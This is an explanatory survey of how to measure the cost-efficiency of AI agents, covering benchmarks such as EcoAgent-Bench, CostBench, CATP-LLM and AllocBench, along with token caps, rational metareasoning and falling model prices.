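An agent that fails most of the time can also have the best ratio. Among the scripted policies, CheapFirst has the lowest cost per success, at about 270 units, and the lowest success rate. *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports a similar pattern across several models run on GAIA.

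| Model | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.6% | $0.023 | $0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% | $2.19 | $3.54 |

Qwen looks 27 times as efficient as Claude by cost per success, but it solved none of the hardest questions, so its cost per success on those is infinite. On 1,000 questions like these, Qwen would give about 176 correct answers for $23, while Claude would give 618 for $2,190. If a correct answer is worth more than about $4.90 to the user and a wrong one does no harm, Claude's extra answers are worth the extra money. Cost per success isn't enough to choose between them because it leaves out the value of the questions left unanswered.

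A token cap can lower the tokens used per success while making the agent less useful. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model repair faulty programs, with 544 runs in each condition. A cap of 1,532 tokens reduced the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179, but the success rate fell from 73.5% to 53.5%.

Most of the saving probably came from cutting off hopeless attempts. Without the cap, 136 runs went on until they hit a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must account for most of the total. But the cap also reduced successful repairs from 400 to 291. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how valuable a repair is and whether someone else can fix the remaining programs.

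### Why a larger budget may not change the choice

EcoAgent-Bench requires an agent to judge whether its evidence is good enough and then act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately by giving agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents recognised the results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions.

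Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and, on its own, answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer then, it got 114 right. Continuing to search therefore used up more searches and led to fewer correct answers.

A second experiment added a backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the first tool always failed, two Qwen3 models switched to the backup after the first useless result, but Llama 3.1 8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. Stating a price for each call had a limited effect on most models. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still tended to wait until the last permitted action before answering, and when the budget doubled, they waited twice as long.

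This could explain some of the overspending on EcoAgent-Bench's cheap questions, but not why GPT-5.4 so often gave up without searching. The remedy that worked for Zhang and colleagues was a rule in the surrounding software that made the agent answer after five results it had judged useless. It raised success on the failing source for every model they tested.

Telling an agent its budget may do little by itself. Nabi and colleagues compared a sentence stating the token budget with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, under the same cap. The agent repaired 57.9% of programs with the budget sentence, 60.7% with the irrelevant one, and 53.5% with neither. The difference between the first two rates is small enough to be chance. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the 4.4-point gain from adding the budget sentence would have looked like an effect of the budget information.

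Budget Tracker, the prompt addition that shows web agents how much of their budget is left, was not tested with this kind of control, so some of its gains could have come from having extra text in the prompt. But the result for program repair may not carry over to web agents, because a count of remaining searches is easier to use than a count of tokens, which an agent can't track well.

How well a model spends its budget also depends on the form of the task. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models 60 tasks of eight types and let them make reusable tools for only three of the types. Three types were common and five were rare, so the best strategy was to wait until a type came up again before using part of the budget on it. In a version with coloured balls, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a type on its first appearance only 24% of the time. When the model had to write working scripts for the same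 sequence of types, it did so 100% of the time.

All four leading models in that test showed the same shift. An agent may therefore ration a budget well in abstract choices but fail to do so while working on a task, and a test of abstract choices alone would miss that failure.

### How far to trust the result

Four other agents worked through command-line software and did much better on EcoAgent-Bench. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 65.1%, with an economic consistency of 53.6%, and passed 96% of the saving group. But these agents saw a different price list, on which a research request cost 200, and they weren't charged the stated prices. The researchers estimated their costs afterwards from running time and changes to files. The file templates may also have revealed which kinds of help were available.

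The command-line results therefore show that these agents could finish both kinds of task, but not that they avoided unnecessary spending. The researchers don't draw any conclusions about costs from these runs. Running the same model with both interfaces at the same prices would show how much of the difference comes from the software.

The scores for the priced-tool agents are also uncertain. Each agent had one attempt per task, and people checked only 45 of the 304 tasks for realism. In a sample of answers from Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the language-model judge's acceptance rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than a human reviewer's, so the true success rates may be even lower.

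#### Do the prices matter?

EcoAgent-Bench sets prices in abstract units, and the ratio between them affects how serious an unnecessary escalation is. Deep research costs about 14 times as much as a local search in the benchmark. Google charges $14 per 1,000 web searches after a free monthly allowance, or 1.4 cents each. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical deep-research task costs about $1 to $3, the price of roughly 70 to 210 searches. The difference is smaller once the cost of reading the search results is included, but a needless escalation could still waste relatively more money in practice than in the benchmark.

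The researchers answer concerns about their prices with a price-perturbation check, which tests how much the findings depend on the exact numbers. Some findings clearly don't depend on them much. Deep research's price would have to fall by about two thirds to fit within a budget of 90. Where GPT-5.4 failed an escalation question and called no tool, it would have failed at any price.

Other results are more sensitive to price changes. If the budget stayed at 90 and every price fell by about a quarter, Sonnet's average cost on the cheap questions would drop from 122 to within the limit. Recalculating the cost of old runs also can't show what an agent would have done if it had seen the new prices, so an evaluator would have to run the agents again to find out.

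#### An intended route is not a minimum

The benchmark's designers decided which action each task should require. Their intended route is a reasonable reference for whether an agent should escalate, but it isn't a computed minimum like the one Liu, Qian and colleagues use in CostBench. An agent that found the evidence for an escalation question with one clever local search could spend 18 units where the designers expected about 322, so subtracting 322 from an agent's cost wouldn't give a true cost gap.

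*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 tasks that does not rely on one intended route. For each task, people listed the facts and intermediate results that could contribute to a solution. The benchmark measures the share of an agent's tool calls that find something new from this list or prepare for a call that does. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both gave the right answer, but Sol found new evidence in two of its three steps, while DeepSeek did so in two of its 15.

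Measuring the share of useful calls identifies repeated and irrelevant work without requiring a particular sequence of tools. However, a high share doesn't guarantee a low cost. If a task asks only for a total, one agent could calculate every subtotal in a separate call and get credit for each, while another could add everything up in a single call. Both would have a perfect share. The measure also ignores what each call costs.

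## Which costs should the total include?

Which route is cheapest depends on what the evaluator counts as a cost and over how many tasks. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in a game, CostBench adds up invented tool prices, and Liu, Wang and colleagues add the price of tokens to a small fee for each search. The same route can be the cheapest by one of these measures and expensive by another.

### Two routes that change places

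Say an agent can get a company's revenue figure from web searches or from a paid database. The searches have lower fees, but the agent has to read several long pages, and tokens cost $2 per million.

| | Web searches | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 3 | 1 |
| Tool fees | 3 cents | 8 cents |
| Tokens read and written | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of tokens | 12 cents | 1 cent |
| Fees plus tokens | 15 cents | 9 cents |
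| Running time | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |

The web searches are cheaper if the evaluator charges only for tools, but the database is cheaper if it also charges for tokens. The two routes would cost the same at a token price of about $0.91 per million.

Including human time can reverse the order again. At $36 an hour, a person's time costs 1 cent a second. If the database gives no source for its figure and someone spends ten seconds longer checking it, the database route costs 19 cents and the web searches are cheaper.

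Counting tool calls requires no prices, but it gives a one-cent search the same weight as a three-dollar research job. Running time is hard to convert into money because a 35-second delay costs nothing in an overnight job but may cost a lot while a customer waits.

### Combining quality and cost in one score

Some evaluators combine several costs into a single price and subtract it from the quality of the result. *CATP-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with OpenCATP, a platform that tests plans for processing images and text. A model builds its plans from ten tools, such as one that sharpens a blurry photo and one that writes a caption. The tools run one after another in 87 tasks, and in the other 24 the plan can split into branches that run at the same time. Each task comes with 100 inputs of different sizes, because a tool costs more to run on a larger image.

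The price of a plan depends on running time and memory use, as it does at cloud services that charge for each run of a program. The combined score is

α × task score − (1 − α) × price,

after rescaling both to a similar range. The weight α is 0.5 by default. This is the λ formulation, with λ equal to (1 − α) ÷ α.

CATP-LLM is a method for training a model to account for costs when it plans. During training, the model is penalized for the cost of its plan so far each time it adds to the plan, and rewarded for the result at the end. The results are averages over the tasks without branches.

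| Method | Task score | Price | Running time | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with worked examples | 0.665 | $0.141 | 2.3 s | 0.208 |
| HYDRA, in which GPT-4 writes code to call the tools | 0.610 | $0.054 | 0.8 s | 0.256 |
| RLTF, a trained Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | $0.200 | 3.3 s | 0.181 |
| CATP-LLM, a trained Llama 2 7B | 0.681 | $0.090 | 1.4 s | 0.261 |

RLTF trains the same small model on the same combined score, but gives it feedback only on finished plans. Its plans produced the best results but cost more than twice as much as CATP-LLM's, so its combined score was one of the lowest. With the same plans, RLTF would score higher than CATP-LLM if α were above about 0.85.

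Without feedback on cost along the way, CATP-LLM's average price rose from $0.090 to $0.164, while its task score rose only from 0.681 to 0.708. Very different plans can have similar combined scores. CATP-LLM's plans cost two thirds more than HYDRA's and gave better results, but the two systems' combined scores are almost equal.

On the tasks with branches, the ranking by price also differed from the ranking by speed. HYDRA's plans cost about a third less than CATP-LLM's but took almost twice as long, because CATP-LLM ran more tools at the same time. CATP-LLM also had a much higher task score, 0.585 against HYDRA's 0.337.

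The dollar figures are unrealistic. An hour of running time at $0.090 for 1.4 seconds would cost more than $200, far more than renting the graphics cards used in the experiments. The figures also cover only the tools, so a plan from GPT-4 has the same price as an identical plan from a small Llama model, although GPT-4 costs much more to run.

### When thinking costs more than it saves

CostBench, DetourBench and ARC-AGI-3 also leave out the cost of the agent's own reasoning, so an agent can think at length to save a fraction of a unit. In a five-step CostBench task, an agent that picks a valid route at random wastes about 0.3 units on average. If a unit were worth one cent and tokens cost $10 per million, that saving would pay for 300 tokens. The prompt asks the agent to list all 15 routes and add up their costs, which probably takes more than 300 tokens. An agent that chose at random would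 then spend less in total than one that always found the cheapest route. If a unit were worth a dollar, the same saving would pay for 30,000 tokens. CostBench's units have no monetary value, so nobody can determine how much reasoning is worthwhile.

Russell and Wefald developed a general answer in the late 1980s, called rational metareasoning. It treats a piece of reasoning as an action with a cost and a benefit. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision, assuming that the agent goes on to reason in the best way, minus the cost of all that reasoning. For a single step of reasoning followed by an immediate choice, this becomes

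expected value of the best choice after reasoning − value of the best choice now − cost of reasoning.

When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

For example, an agent might know that tool A costs 30 units, while tool B has complicated discount rules. The agent thinks B has a 25% chance of costing 20 and a 75% chance of costing 50. Without working through the rules, it should choose A. Working through them would save 10 units a quarter of the time, or 2.5 units on average, so the agent should do so only if the work costs less than 2.5 units. If B cost either 35 or 50, working out which would be pointless, because the agent would choose A anyway. Liu's (1999) *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, lists the same two reasons not to compute: the time costs more than the gain, or the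 computation can't make a difference.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) applied the idea to the board game Othello. Their program valued each computation as if it were the last before the move. They showed that this assumption fails in general, since two computations may be useless separately but change the decision together. Even so, the program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

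Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that a good reasoner may often reach the same solution with less computation by not searching for that sequence. An alternative is to choose a rule in advance that works well on average. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* does this by looking for the best program a given machine can run, rather than the best amount of thought for each decision. A fixed cap on reasoning tokens is a simple rule of this kind, though it will be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

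### How much reasoning does a tool call need?

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) ran 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with six different caps on the reasoning before the answer. In each task, a model reads a request, chooses one of two to four functions and fills in the details.

| Reasoning cap in tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
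| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with reasoning capped at 32 tokens, or about two sentences. In a finer test, the Qwen models did best with a cap of 8 to 16 tokens. Reasoning beyond that point made the answers worse, so these models should have stopped there even if tokens were free.

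The smallest model's errors suggest why. Without reasoning, it chose the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of tasks. With 32 tokens of reasoning, this fell to 1.5%, because the model used them to work out which function it needed. With 256 tokens, it rose to 28%, and in another 18% of tasks the model called a function that wasn't on the list. For one weather request, it tried to call a function for photosynthesis.

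Qi also recorded the smallest cap at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each task correctly. The model answered 167 of the 200 tasks correctly with at least one cap. Of these 167, 88 needed no reasoning and 60 needed a cap of 32 tokens, so 32 tokens or fewer were enough for 88.6% of them. The smallest sufficient cap averaged 27.6 tokens.

That average is a minimum found with hindsight, and an agent could match it only by knowing the right cap for each task in advance. Choosing the right cap every time would give 83.5% correct answers, compared with 64% for a fixed cap of 32 tokens. Some of this difference is probably luck, because a task counts as solved if any of six attempts succeeds. Raising the cap from 0 to 32 tokens corrected 60 answers but made 20 correct ones wrong. Qi tried to predict which tasks would benefit from reasoning by measuring how unsure the model was before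 it started, but this did no better than always allowing 32 tokens.

The Qwen models always reasoned until they reached the token cap, while Phi-3-mini finished early in 68% of tasks when the cap was 256 tokens, and its accuracy fell less. All three are small models without special training in long reasoning, and Qi notes that models with such training may do best with far more than 32 tokens. Each task also required only one tool call, so the results don't show how much an agent should reason before its first call when a task needs twenty.

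### Costs that pay off later

An evaluator also has to choose how many tasks to add up costs over. Suppose a task costs 3 units by hand, or 1 unit with a script that costs 10 units to write. For four tasks, the script raises the total from 12 units to 14, but for twenty it lowers the total from 60 to 30. The script saves money only for more than five tasks, so an evaluator who looks at one task at a time will always count writing it as waste.

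AllocBench, by Wang and Xu, tests this kind of investment by letting a model make tools for only three of the eight task types in a series. A tool earns a point for the current task and for every later task of its type, so the model has to judge which types will recur.

The benchmark presents the same 24 series in four versions that differ only in the form of the decision. The percentages in this table show the share of a model's commitments made when a type first appeared.

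| How the model commits to a type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a coloured ball | 28% | 4% | 15% | 24% |
| Claims a type of maths problem | 33% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Claims it by submitting code, which earns the points even if it's wrong | 99% | 92% | 85% | 39% |
| Writes a script that has to work | 100% | 99% | 88% | 100% |

Three of the four models became hasty when they had to submit code, even though the points didn't depend on whether the code worked. The maths problems alone didn't have this effect. Opus wrote "Still gathering information; too early to commit a keep" while it was choosing balls, but when it had to write scripts, it concentrated on the current problem.

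Committing early isn't necessarily a mistake for a model that doesn't know how the benchmark works. Wang and Xu calculate that on their tasks, waiting for a second appearance earns 43.0 points per series and committing at the first earns 34.6. But they designed the series so that a rare type always appears among the first three tasks, and they didn't tell the models how common each type was. If every mix of types were equally likely, the two strategies would earn nearly the same, 37.0 and 36.7 points. This weakens the case that the models chose badly, but it doesn't explain why the same model waited in one version and not in another.

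The size of the gap is less certain for the GPT models. GPT-5.4-mini wrote no scripts in 13 of the 24 series, so its 88% comes from few decisions. Both GPT models also ran with reasoning turned off, because the interface didn't allow reasoning and tools together. They might wait more often with reasoning on.

Wang and Xu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the abstract ball game, and its share of first-appearance commitments fell from 74% to 6%. However, the model showed no clear improvement on maths problems. Wang and Xu suggest that one agent should decide whether a tool is worth building and another should build it.

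#### Adding a price for each tool

The main test limits the number of tools but doesn't deduct points for them. In an additional experiment with Claude Haiku, each tool also lowered the score by a fixed number of points. The results below are for a limit of three tools. For the code version, they come from the variant in which the code doesn't have to work.

| Price of a tool | Best possible result | Haiku, coloured balls | Haiku, submitting code |
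|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 0.1 | −33.4 | −38.5 |

A common type of task appears about 17 times in a series of 60, so a tool for it is worth building at 10 points but not at 24. The best plan, which relies on knowing the whole series in advance, builds an average of three tools per series when they are free and only 0.04 when they cost 24 points each. The length of the series matters as much as the price. In a series of 30, a common type would appear only eight or nine times, and even a 10-point tool would usually cost more than it saved.

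Wang and Xu conclude that Haiku responds to the price when it chooses balls but not when it writes code. As the price rose, Haiku became less likely to keep a ball at its first appearance. But it scored −33.4 points in the abstract version, where a model that bought nothing would score zero, so it was buying far too much there too.

### Real money and falling prices

Prices in real money make a cost gap meaningful to a buyer, but they go out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months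 later.

The rate varies too much for an evaluator to update an old figure by dividing it by 13 for each year that has passed. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another.

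Suppose an evaluator publishes a reference minimum of 30 cents for a task, all of it for running the model. A year later, if costs fell at the average rate, the same result would cost about 2.3 cents. A new agent that spent 10 cents would have an attainment of 3 against the published minimum, although attainment should never exceed 1. Against the current minimum, its attainment would be 0.23. A fixed budget also goes out of date. If 50 cents once covered a single attempt, it would now cover 13, and almost any working agent could pass a test that used to require careful spending.

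Falling model prices can also change which route is cheapest, because tool fees may not fall with them. In the revenue example, the web searches cost 15 cents and the database cost 9. If tokens became 13 times cheaper and the fees stayed the same, the web searches would cost about 3.9 cents and the database 8.1. More reasoning would also become worthwhile, since the 0.3 cents at stake in the CostBench example would pay for 3,900 tokens instead of 300. Token prices may fall more slowly than this, because the price of a given score also falls when newer models need fewer tokens to reach it.

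Invented units avoid the problem. CostBench's minimum costs are as exact now as they were in 2025, because its tool prices don't depend on market prices. An evaluator who prefers real money can publish the number of tokens, tool calls, seconds and minutes of human work for each route, with a dated price list. Other people can then recalculate the minimum, but they have to compare all the routes again because a different one may now be cheapest. They also need new token counts for each new model, since it may use more or fewer tokens on the same route.
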